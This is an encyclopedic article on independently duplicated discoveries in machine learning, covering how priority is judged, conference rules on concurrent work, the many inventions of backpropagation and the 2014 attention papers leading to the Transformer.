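# Concurrent and duplicated discoveries in machine learning and alignment research

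## When do two results count as one discovery made twice?

Multiple discovery happens when two or more researchers independently reach the same result. The usual example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out separately in the seventeenth century. Machine learning and AI alignment also have cases of multiple discovery. Some of these repeats came decades apart, as with backpropagation, an algorithm central to modern AI, and some came within days.

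Deciding whether a pair of papers belongs on the list is often harder than it is with calculus. Two teams may publish the same formula because both read the same paper the month before, because they were watching each other's work, or because they share a member. Telling these situations apart takes some knowledge of what the researchers build and how they publish.

### Networks, training and language models

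A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, feed the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same while the activations vary with the input. Researchers can change a network's behaviour by altering either the weights or the activations.

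Training is the search for good weights. Engineers first choose a loss, a formula that gives one number for how wrong the network's output is on a set of examples. A program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. For a weight *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size η, the update is

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

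where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes. The program repeats this over and over on fresh examples. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all those rates efficiently. A good deal of machine learning research consists of proposing a new loss, a new arrangement of layers or a new update rule, so a "result" in this field can be a single line of algebra.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes a passage cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss at that point is −log *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. To write text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs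 the model again. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further on smaller, selected data to turn it into an assistant.

### How a result becomes public

Most researchers in the field first post a paper as a preprint, which anyone can read before peer review. They usually post it on arXiv, a server that records the date of each version. Formal publication then happens mainly at yearly conferences rather than in journals. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

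A paper's first public date can fall many months before its conference date. ICLR's timetable for 2027 is fairly typical. Full papers were due by 16 September 2026, reviews came out on 29 October, and decisions are due on 9 December. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, but authors may post a preprint at any point. One stated aim of the rules at NeurIPS (2026) is to let authors have the "date-stamp" of a public preprint during review.

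The conferences also differ in which submissions they make public. According to ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the 2025 edition, every submission became public at once, so an anonymous submission can be the first public version of a result. At NeurIPS, a rejected paper becomes public only if its authors opt in within two weeks of the decision. If a team's paper was rejected there and the team never posted a preprint, there may be no public record that it found the same result as someone else.

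### Duplicates, singletons and the terms around them

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963) called similar discoveries by scientists working independently "multiples". His earlier paper *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) contrasted them with "singletons", discoveries made only once, and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

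A *duplicate*, also called a multiple, is a result that two or more groups reached independently. A *singleton* is a result with only one known independent discoverer, so which results count as singletons can change as the records change. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of the English scientist Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other people made them again. Those later discoveries would have passed for singletons until Cavendish's work became known.

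The *lag* is the time between the first public versions of two duplicate results. A *common precursor* is an earlier publication, dataset, tool or talk that both groups started from.

A *rediscovery* is a duplicate made years later by people who did not know the earlier work. Merton explains that this happens even to published results because publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone takes it in. The finding gets lost among the large volume of other information, and somebody has to announce it again. By that account, a rediscovery need not be wasted effort, since people may notice the second announcement after missing the first.

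*Pre-emption* occurs when researchers stop or redirect their work because a rival's result is already public. For example, a doctoral student six weeks from finishing a project might see the same result on arXiv and switch to another project. No second paper appears, so anyone counting duplicates misses this one. At least one institution existed partly to make pre-emption happen earlier. Merton describes the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American clearing house of the 1950s that aimed to spare scientists the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to send, that somebody else had already done the work. Pre-emption also makes it possible to argue for the claim about singletons. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts researchers' strong concern with priority among the more plausible arguments for that claim, since it suggests they know others are close behind. However, a singleton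 with five abandoned rival projects looks the same from outside as a singleton with none.

### Four questions for each case

For any two results that might be the same discovery, one can ask exactly what they share, what evidence shows that the groups worked independently, what both groups had read, and how much time passed between the results.

Two papers can share an idea, an equation, a finding or only a name, and a match on one of these does not imply a match on the others. For example, many groups can share the idea of training a model to prefer the better of two answers but write different losses, and groups that start from different theories can end with the same loss. Equations are the easiest to check, by renaming the symbols and setting any extra constants to one or zero to see whether the two are the same or one is a special case of the other. Experimental findings match if both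 teams measured the same relationship and saw it go the same way, since the numbers will rarely agree exactly. Names are poor evidence because different methods can share a name, and a literature search can miss a rediscovery published under a new one.

The best evidence of independence is a dated record from before the rival result was public, such as a draft, a conference submission or a history of changes to the code. A statement in the paper that the other work was concurrent is weaker evidence, though it is stronger if both teams make it. A missing citation is almost no evidence, because a team that knew about the other work could also have failed to cite it. People can also be honestly mistaken about where their ideas came from. Merton quotes Sigmund Freud, who wrote that careful investigation turns up "hidden and long-forgotten sources" behind ideas that seem original, and admitted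 that many of his own ideas had proved less original than they seemed.

Timing can help show whether two teams worked independently. If a project needs three months of experiments and the two papers appear five days apart, the second team cannot have built its paper from the first team's preprint. It might still have heard the first team give a talk or reviewed its paper before it was public. NeurIPS and ICML both forbid reviewers to use ideas from submissions that are not yet public, which suggests that ideas can spread through peer review.

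How much of a result was found twice depends on what both groups had read. In the 1880s, by the account Merton reprints, Freud suggested to the eye specialist Königstein that cocaine might work as an anaesthetic for the eye, and he also talked about cocaine with another friend, Carl Koller. Koller did the decisive experiment, and Königstein then asked for recognition as co-discoverer. Whether or not Königstein deserved it, the case is not evidence that doctors everywhere were about to discover local anaesthesia, because both men had been talking to Freud. In machine learning, the shared source is usually a widely read paper, a public dataset or a piece of shared software. If that source already contained nine of the ten steps to a result, the two groups duplicated only the last step.

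The lag should run from first public version to first public version, because conference dates can put two papers in the wrong order. Even then, it measures the time between publications, not between discoveries. In 1881–82, Josef Breuer treated the patient whose case helped to start psychoanalysis. The French psychologist Pierre Janet published overlapping ideas in 1889, before Breuer had published his, although by Freud's account Breuer had done the work first. Merton notes that Freud then persuaded a reluctant Breuer to publish early because Janet had anticipated some of the results. Presumably some teams also rush out a paper after seeing a rival preprint. This shortens the lag, so a lag of a week may correspond to a difference of several months in when the work was done.

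### Pairs that only look independent

Parallel follow-ups are the most common source of confusion. For example, three groups might carry out an obvious extension suggested in a striking paper within a few months of its release. Even if no group copied another, only the step they took beyond the original paper counts as a duplicate discovery, because the rest of what their results share came from that paper. If the paper itself proposed that step, the groups independently discovered very little.

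Races between known rivals need different handling because the teams don't choose the problem independently. Each knows that the other is after the same target, and rivalry is a strong motive. In a survey that Merton cites, eminent American scientists named it as a motive for their work more often than anything except curiosity. A race can still end in a true duplicate, provided each side had its result before learning how the other got there. But if the slower team hears that its rival has succeeded, even without details, it learns that the problem can be solved and is worth more effort. A race is therefore decent evidence that a problem was solvable with the tools of the day, but weak evidence that outsiders would have thought of trying it.

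Two results with an author in common do not count as duplicates, because that person could have carried the idea from one team to the other, and without unusually good records nobody can show that they didn't. Conferences are also strict about overlapping authors, but for other reasons. NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by an overlapping set of authors as prior work, and may reject both papers if publishing one would leave the other with too little to add. "Concurrent" can also refer to authors' own work, as in ICML's use of "concurrent submissions" for papers that the same authors send to the same conference. ICML requires these papers to cite each other if a reader who skimmed both would wonder how they differ.

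### What conferences mean by "concurrent"

Conferences usually have a rule for which papers count as "concurrent". Reviewers judge novelty by comparison with earlier work, and it would be unfair to reject a paper for failing to discuss something that came out the week before the deadline, so each conference sets a cutoff. For NeurIPS 2025, papers that appeared online after 1 March 2025 generally counted as concurrent, and authors did not have to compare their work with them. NeurIPS kept the 1 March cutoff for 2026 but asks more of authors. ICLR and ICML set their cutoffs by counting back from the submission deadline.

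| Edition | Where the line falls | Papers only on arXiv | What authors owe to work past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Online after 1 March 2025 | Same rule as for published papers | No comparison |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers | Citation, discussion and, where feasible, an experimental comparison; but no rejection on the basis of the comparison |
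| ICLR 2025 | Peer-reviewed publication on or after 1 July 2024 | Authors may be excused for not knowing them | No comparison |
| ICLR 2026 | Peer-reviewed publication on or after 24 July 2025 | No comparison, whatever their age | No comparison; citation strongly encouraged if authors know of the work |
| ICML 2026 | Public less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | Left to judgement and the habits of the subfield | No discussion, though it is welcome |

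The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. ICLR described its 2025 window as four months, although the dates it gave, 1 July and 1 October, are three months apart. A year later, the window was two months. NeurIPS leaves hard cases, including when a paper was published, to the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews.

Whether an earlier preprint counts against a paper can depend on the conference, even when nothing has changed about what either team had read. Suppose one team posts a preprint on arXiv on 10 February 2025 and never submits it to a conference. A second team submits the same result to NeurIPS that May. The preprint appeared before NeurIPS's cutoff of 1 March, so it counts as earlier work and reviewers can hold it against the second team. NeurIPS rejects the paper, and in September the second team submits it unchanged to ICLR. The preprint is now seven months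 old, but ICLR doesn't require a comparison with it because it exists only on arXiv.

These rules use dates to decide which papers authors must compare their work against, but independence depends on what people knew. NeurIPS counted a preprint from 15 March 2025 as concurrent, even though researchers had about two months to read it and borrow from it before the mid-May deadline. The 2026 NeurIPS rule reflects this difference. It counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and submissions very similar to a concurrent paper get extra scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit.

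Publication dates can also make independent work look derivative. An author who reinvents a method from 1975 can't claim concurrency under anyone's rule, but may never have heard of the original.

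## How many times was backpropagation invented?

At least seven people or groups arrived at backpropagation between the mid-1960s and 1987, apparently independently. Some of them were modelling chemical plants or analysing rounding errors and had no interest in neural networks. Whether they all count as inventors depends on whether "backpropagation" means a way of computing derivatives or the use of that method to train networks. The people who made it famous are best known for a set of experiments.

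### The calculation

The smallest network that shows backpropagation has two weights in a row, *w*₁ and *w*₂. For an input *x*, the hidden value is *h* = *w*₁*x* and the output is *y* = *w*₂*h*. With a target *t*, the loss is *L* = ½(*y* − *t*)². If *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 3 and *t* = 1, running the network forwards gives *h* = 1, *y* = 3 and *L* = 2.

The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input:

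- ∂*L*/∂*y* = *y* − *t* = 2
- ∂*L*/∂*w*₂ = ∂*L*/∂*y* · *h* = 2 · 1 = 2
- ∂*L*/∂*h* = ∂*L*/∂*y* · *w*₂ = 2 · 3 = 6
- ∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = ∂*L*/∂*h* · *x* = 6 · 2 = 12

The program computes ∂*L*/∂*y* once and uses it twice, directly for *w*₂ and through ∂*L*/∂*h* for *w*₁. Raising *w*₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 raises the loss from 2 to about 2.012, which agrees with the derivative of 12. With a step size of 0.01, one update moves *w*₁ to 0.38 and *w*₂ to 2.98, and the loss falls to about 0.8.

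Every line here is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), argues that there was still something left to invent, because there are also many inefficient ways to apply the chain rule to a large network. The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, which takes a million and one runs for a million weights. The backward pass takes a small fixed multiple of the computation in one run, however many weights there are. For computations built only from additions and multiplications, *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, by the mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012), puts the multiple at three, counting multiplications. Backpropagation does need extra memory, since the program has to keep values such as *h*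 until the backward pass uses them.

### The method outside neural networks

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a rocket, over time. In the early 1960s, engineers wanted to know how a small change to an early command would affect the end of the journey. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 calculated this by working backwards from the end, stage by stage, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation so that it used only the chain rule. Their method is the calculation described above if the stages are treated as layers and the commands as weights. This chronology comes from Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

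Schmidhuber nevertheless calls this work a precursor. The control theorists passed derivatives only from one stage to the previous one. They did not handle links that skip stages, and they did not save computation where connections are missing. The distinction is fairly fine, and Schmidhuber (2014) conceded in *Who invented backpropagation?*, a message to a machine learning mailing list, that such refinements may have seemed obvious to the people involved.

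Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, developed the method to study rounding errors. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, and he wanted to know how much these errors affect the final answer. The effect of an error at one step depends on the derivative of the final result with respect to that step's value, so he needed the derivatives for every step. According to Griewank, he thought of the method in 1970, one afternoon in a Copenhagen park. His thesis of that year covered any computation made of differentiable steps and included working code, but did not mention neural networks. He wrote it in Finnish, published some of the results in English in 1976, and never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients.

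Griewank found several more cases. Ostrovskii, who was modelling chemical processes, used the method about five years before Linnainmaa, but he and his colleagues didn't publish it until 1971. Bert Speelpenning reached it by 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, after a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be evaluated with about the same amount of computation as the function itself. By then, the neural network version had been in *Nature* for most of a year.

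Paul Werbos connected the method to neural networks. His 1974 Harvard thesis described it for any ordered sequence of variables, used it to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation, and discussed networks only briefly. Schmidhuber dates the first real application to networks to a paper that Werbos presented in 1981 and published in 1982. Werbos later recalled that he had wanted to train multilayer networks this way since about 1971, and that his committee was sceptical. One sceptic was Larry Ho, who wrote with Bryson a control theory textbook that some writers now cite as an early source of backpropagation. If Werbos remembered correctly, even an expert on the control version did not see its potential for networks.

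### Three versions in 1985

David Parker issued a report in 1985 on a procedure he called "learning-logic". Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in France, published a training method in French in the proceedings of the Cognitiva 85 conference. In September of that year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) issued *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a technical report from San Diego on what they called the generalized delta rule. They acknowledged that Parker had "independently derived a similar generalization" and that LeCun had studied a "roughly similar" scheme.

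The San Diego rule gives each hidden unit *j* an error signal

δⱼ = *f*′(netⱼ) · Σₖ δₖ *w*ₖⱼ

where netⱼ is the weighted sum arriving at the unit, *f* is the function that turns it into the unit's output, and the sum runs over the units *k* that receive that output. Linnainmaa's rule, in Griewank's notation, is

ūⱼ = Σₖ ūₖ *d*ₖⱼ

where ūⱼ is the effect of step *j* on the final result and *d*ₖⱼ is the rate at which step *k* responds to step *j*. In a network that rate is *w*ₖⱼ · *f*′(netⱼ). Substituting it makes the two rules identical except for a minus sign, which appears because δ measures how fast the error falls. A formula for rounding errors and a formula for learning, published fifteen years apart, are therefore the same result.

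LeCun's method resembles backpropagation less closely. It also sent a signal backwards through the layers, but it used a different equation. LeCun told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, that his method passed back "virtual targets", the values that the hidden units ought to have produced, whereas backpropagation passes back derivatives.

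The San Diego group also ran experiments. The best known are in a short letter to *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). One used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the other person. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, it also got the remaining four right.

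The input had a separate unit for each person, so it contained no information about nationality or age. Six hidden units received the person's identity. After training, one mainly separated English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family. Nobody had programmed the network to represent any of these. This is what people mean by hidden layers learning useful representations, and it made the method interesting to psychologists as well as engineers.

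| Contribution | Earliest known version | Later independent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient derivatives for any differentiable computation | Linnainmaa, 1970; perhaps Ostrovskii, about 1965 | Werbos, Speelpenning, Parker, Rumelhart, Griewank |
| Applying them to neural networks | Werbos, 1981–82 | Parker, Rumelhart; LeCun in a different form |
| Showing that backpropagation gives hidden units useful features | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985–86 | None known |

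Even the last row is disputed. Schmidhuber points out that Shun-ichi Amari and a student trained a five-layer network, with two layers of adjustable weights, in the late 1960s. He maintains that the network learned useful internal representations about two decades before the San Diego work. Amari also used gradient descent, but with a less efficient method than backpropagation.

### Schmidhuber's complaint and Hinton's reply

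When Geoffrey Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Honda credited him with creating several technologies, "including the backpropagation algorithm". Schmidhuber responded in April 2020 with a long critique, described in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, listing six attributions he considered false or misleading. He argues that Linnainmaa published backpropagation, Werbos applied it to networks, and the San Diego group analysed a known method experimentally, though he does not deny that the analysis was valuable. He thinks inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents something should say so after learning of the original.

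Hinton answered on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, "long after people in other fields had invented it", and that the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history when it first published. He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he thought this made it popular. He had told the writer Martin Ford much the same, describing the versions before Rumelhart's as "mainly independent inventions".

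The two men therefore agree on most of the chronology. Schmidhuber still objects that researchers who republished the method in the 1980s left out the earlier work even in later surveys. Ignorance may excuse a paper from 1986, but it's a poor excuse for a survey written decades later, and Hinton's reply does not address that point. Schmidhuber concedes an apparent conflict of interest, since his histories give a prominent place to his own team's work, including a claim to an early form of attention. On backpropagation, however, he is arguing for other people's priority, and Griewank's history supports him on Linnainmaa. The argument resurfaced when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* (Wadhwa, 2024) treats it as a sign of a deeper problem in how society rewards innovation.

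Much of the dispute comes from treating priority and influence as the same thing. Linnainmaa has a strong claim to priority, but neural network researchers had not read him, and Griewank reports that his work drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Rumelhart was not first but had enormous influence. Werbos arguably had both, since he was about a decade ahead of Rumelhart and was thinking about networks. However, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey that draws on an account from 1989, reports that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

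Influence matters more than priority in estimating how soon a result would have arrived without its famous discoverers. A 1970 Helsinki thesis contained the method, but no one has shown that it made trained multilayer networks arrive any sooner.

### Why so close together?

The repeats fall into two patterns. Over more than twenty years, people in separate fields found the method for their own purposes, usually years apart. Then in 1985, three groups in a single field published answers to the same question within months of each other. Isolation explains the first pattern well enough, since people in different fields had no reason to read one another's journals. The 1985 cluster could have come from contact between the groups, cheaper computers, or a problem they had all read about.

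LeCun and Hinton certainly had contact. In Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalls describing his algorithm to Terry Sejnowski, one of Hinton's collaborators, at a French workshop in 1985. Sejnowski told Hinton about a "kid in France" working on the same things, and Hinton sought LeCun out at a conference a few months later. But LeCun dates his idea to about 1982, and by Rumelhart's recollection, he derived his own method the same year. These dates and the difference between their methods count against copying. According to the 2015 survey, the San Diego group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery.

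The 1982 dates rest on memory, which is not always reliable. LeCun also told Mitchell that nothing on backpropagation had appeared by the summer of 1986, when the San Diego report was about ten months old, though he may have been thinking of the book that later included it as a chapter. Somebody may well have published sooner after hearing about a rival, but probably nobody got the algorithm that way.

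Schmidhuber emphasises hardware, noting that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970 and that desktop machines had just reached the wealthier university labs. Marvin Minsky, a leading critic of early neural networks, later said that he had known of Werbos's idea and thought it impractical, partly because the computers of 1970 were too slow and expensive.

Yet the famous experiments were tiny. The family-tree network had 576 connections and processed 150,000 examples during training. At roughly six arithmetic operations per connection per example, that is about half a billion operations. The fastest computers of the late 1960s could do a million operations a second, and at that speed training would have taken around nine minutes. Someone with access to such a machine could have done a single run in 1970, but the dozens of failed runs that usually come before a good one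 would have been much harder to get.

Backpropagation could be derived with pencil and paper, so cheap computing mattered most for persuading people that it worked. When Rumelhart described the method to Hinton in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves but that are still far from the best. No one had a proof that it wouldn't. Rumelhart and colleagues presented their simulations as evidence that the problem was not serious in practice, and called this their main empirical contribution.

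The shared problem came from Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Networks with no hidden units had a simple learning rule guaranteed to work, but they could not solve some very easy tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Hidden units removed that limit, but nobody had an equally powerful rule for training them. Rumelhart and colleagues opened their 1985 report with this problem, which LeCun had also found as an undergraduate by reading the literature of the 1960s.

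Researchers also had to switch to smooth units. Most early work used units that output either 0 or 1. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at its threshold, where it is infinite, so there is no useful derivative to pass back. With smooth units, the chain rule gives the required derivatives in about a page of algebra. The shared problem is therefore the best explanation for why the 1985 methods were so alike.

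It explains the date less well. By 1985 the book had been out for sixteen years, and Werbos had connected the problem and the method long before then, with little response. For most of the 1970s, very few people were trying to solve the problem. By LeCun's account, hardly anyone outside Japan was working on neural networks in 1980, and a small community was forming again by 1983.

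## Were attention and its later variants each found by several groups?

By 2014 far more people were working on neural networks than in the early 1980s, and the next famous duplicate discovery took weeks instead of years. It was attention, the central operation in modern language models. Two groups published essentially the same formula about seven weeks apart, and a third published a closely related one in between. The Transformer, the 2017 design that made attention famous, has no known duplicate. Some later improvements to attention were duplicated, but at least one well-known pair consists of two different methods.

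### A weighted average

Attention computes a weighted average of a list of vectors, called *values*. To set the weights, the network produces a *query*, a vector that represents the information relevant at that step, and compares the query with a *key* for each value. Each comparison gives a score. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. In the earliest versions, the same vector served as both key and value.

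Suppose a network is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to produce "chat". It gives the three English words scores of 0, 1 and 3. Raising *e* to those powers gives 1, 2.72 and 20.09, so the weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 (real ones are long vectors), the output is

0.042 · 10 + 0.114 · 20 + 0.844 · 30 ≈ 28.02

A simpler program could pick the word with the highest score and output 30, but it would be much harder to train. Raising the score of "black" from 1 to 1.1 moves the average from 28.02 to 27.92, so backpropagation can compute how each score affects the loss. With the same change, the simpler program still outputs 30, so the derivative is zero. Units that output only 0 or 1 caused the same problem in the 1960s.

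In 1964, long before neural networks used attention, the statisticians Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a similar formula. It estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the data points closest to the new case. If a bell curve sets the weights and all the keys have the same length, their formula reduces to a softmax over scores. In attention, the network also learns which vectors to compare.

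### Three papers in seven weeks

The translation networks of early 2014 were recurrent, which means that they read one word at a time and updated a running summary. An encoder network compressed the whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a decoder network wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. They kept a vector *h*ⱼ for every source word and gave the decoder a new average of them for each word *i* of the translation:

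*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

A small network computes the score *e*ᵢⱼ from the decoder's latest state and *h*ⱼ. When both systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the older design trained on the longer ones.

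Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, had no interest in translation. They wanted a network that could learn simple programs, such as copying or sorting a list, and they gave it an external memory made up of rows *M*(*i*). To read from the memory, the network computes

*r* = Σᵢ *w*(*i*) *M*(*i*), where *w*(*i*) = exp(β*K*[*k*, *M*(*i*)]) / Σⱼ exp(β*K*[*k*, *M*(*j*)])

Here *k* is what would now be called the query, *K* measures the angle between two vectors, and β controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. The full machine can also blend these weights with those of the previous step, shift them to neighbouring rows and sharpen them. Without those three steps, the formula is the Montreal one with a different way of scoring. Unlike the translation system, the machine can also write to its memory. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it copied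 sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, while a standard recurrent network broke down soon after 20.

The third group worked on answering questions about stories and large collections of facts. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, stored each sentence in a memory slot *m*ᵢ and retrieved the one that best matched the question *x*:

*o* = argmaxᵢ *s*(*x*, *m*ᵢ)

"Argmax" means "the item with the highest score", so in the example above this system outputs 30. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it first retrieves "Joe left the milk", then searches again and finds "Joe travelled to the office". On the hardest of the simulated stories it answered 99.9% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for a standard recurrent network. But the training data had to mark which sentences contained the answer, because backpropagation can't pass a useful gradient through the choice of a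 single sentence.

*Memory Networks* therefore shares an idea with the other two papers but not the equation. Its successor, *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), came out the following March and does have the equation. According to *Working Memory Networks* (2018), the successor replaced the hard choice with soft attention and no longer needed the marked sentences. The successor isn't a third discovery, because Weston was an author of both it and *Memory Networks*, whose first version had already cited the Montreal paper as a variant of its own approach.

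### How independent were they?

Weston and colleagues posted *Memory Networks* on 15 October 2014, and they remark in their slides that *Neural Turing Machines* followed five days later. Five days is too short for either team to have built on the other's preprint. The blog post *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016) and the paper *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016) both describe the two teams as reaching similar ideas separately. However, the two papers use different equations.

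The pair with matching equations is harder to judge, because seven weeks is long enough to read a preprint and borrow from it. Graves and colleagues do not cite the Montreal paper, but that is weak evidence of independence, particularly as they cite Google's translation paper of September 2014 and thank one of its authors, so they had some contact with the field. Graves's earlier work is better evidence. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, August 2013) described a network that produces handwriting from typed text. It already used a weighted average over the characters, but the weights came from bell curves placed along the text, and as Bahdanau and colleagues explain, their centres could move only forwards. This suits handwriting, which follows the order of the text, but suits translation badly because German and English order their words differently.

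Graves had most of the mechanism a year before either paper. He only needed to replace weights based on position with weights based on content, and he hardly needed the Montreal group's work to do that. His handwriting paper was also a precursor to both papers, since Bahdanau and colleagues discuss it as a similar approach. The duplicate discovery was therefore fairly narrow. Two groups working on different problems saw that a network could score the items by their content and that they could still train the whole system by backpropagation. The groups behind flow matching, a later training method, also started from different problems.

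Schmidhuber's claim to an early form of attention rests on still earlier work, from 1992. Weston and colleagues list this work among their predecessors and describe it as two networks, one of which has fast-changing weights that can act as a memory. If such a memory stores each value *v*ᵢ by adding the product of *v*ᵢ and its key *k*ᵢ to a table of weights, then multiplying the table by a query *q* gives Σᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) *v*ᵢ. This is attention without the softmax, so with scores of 0, 1 and 3, the example returns 110 instead of an average between 10 and 30. Whether the 2014 papers count as rediscoveries of it depends on how much the softmax matters. It matters a good deal in practice, though researchers have since built working models without it.

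### Bahdanau's account

In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an email that Bahdanau had sent him about two years earlier. Bahdanau had been an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and doubted that a whole sentence would fit into one vector. His first design had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. It summed over all the routes they might take. This design was too hard to build in the five weeks left of the internship, and Kyunghyun Cho recognised it as equivalent to an earlier model by Graves. A simpler design that moved both cursors forward in step partly worked but was inelegant.

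Then Bahdanau thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He recalled being inspired by translation exercises at school, in which a pupil's eyes move back and forth between the two texts. He wrote the idea as a softmax and a weighted average, and it worked on the first try. The team hurried to post a preprint because it knew a group at Google was ahead with a much larger translation system. About six weeks later, the team saw *Neural Turing Machines*, which contained "exactly the same idea" with a completely different motivation.

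The published papers support most of this. The formulas match, the dates fit, and the Montreal paper discusses the Google system. One small detail looks wrong. Eight years later, Bahdanau remembered Bengio adding the word "attention" to the conclusion in a late revision, but in the September 2014 text it appears in the description of the decoder. The email also slightly weakens the claim of independence, since Bahdanau thought he might have read Graves's handwriting paper after Cho's remark.

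Bahdanau also believed that someone else would soon have found the idea if he, Graves and the others had been working on something else. He thought it was nearly obvious once graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, were fast enough. But discoverers are not neutral judges of how inevitable their discoveries were. *Neural Turing Machines* is firmer evidence, because it shows that a second team had the formula within seven weeks. However, that team's lead author, Graves, had also written the common precursor, so if he had never worked on neural networks, both the precursor and the second discovery would have been missing.

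### The Transformer as a package

For the next three years, researchers mostly added attention to recurrent networks. In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their Transformer uses self-attention, which computes a query for each position in a text and uses it to average over the other positions. A recurrent network has to process words one after another, whereas self-attention processes them all at once during training, which suits graphics processors.

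Attention takes a weighted average, which stays the same when the items are shuffled, so attention alone could not use word order. The team added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each word's vector to mark its position. They also divided each score by √*d*, where *d* is the number of components in each query and key vector. If the components are independent with variance 1, a score has variance *d*, so with *d* = 64 scores typically differ by about 8 or more. A gap of 8 makes one weight nearly 3,000 times the other, and the softmax then barely responds to small changes in the scores. Dividing by √64 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

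Most of the parts had a history, much of which Vaswani and colleagues set out themselves:

| Part | Purpose | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Connects every position to every other | Reading comprehension, summarisation and other tasks |
| Dot-product scores | Compare queries and keys cheaply | Common, but without the division by √*d* |
| Eight attention "heads" in parallel | Allow several different averages at once | None cited |
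| Position encodings | Mark word order | Learned and fixed versions |
| Residual connections and layer normalisation | Keep deep stacks of layers trainable | Standard techniques from other networks |

The ideas in the Transformer also came from several people. By the team's account, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the position encoding. The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after training for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

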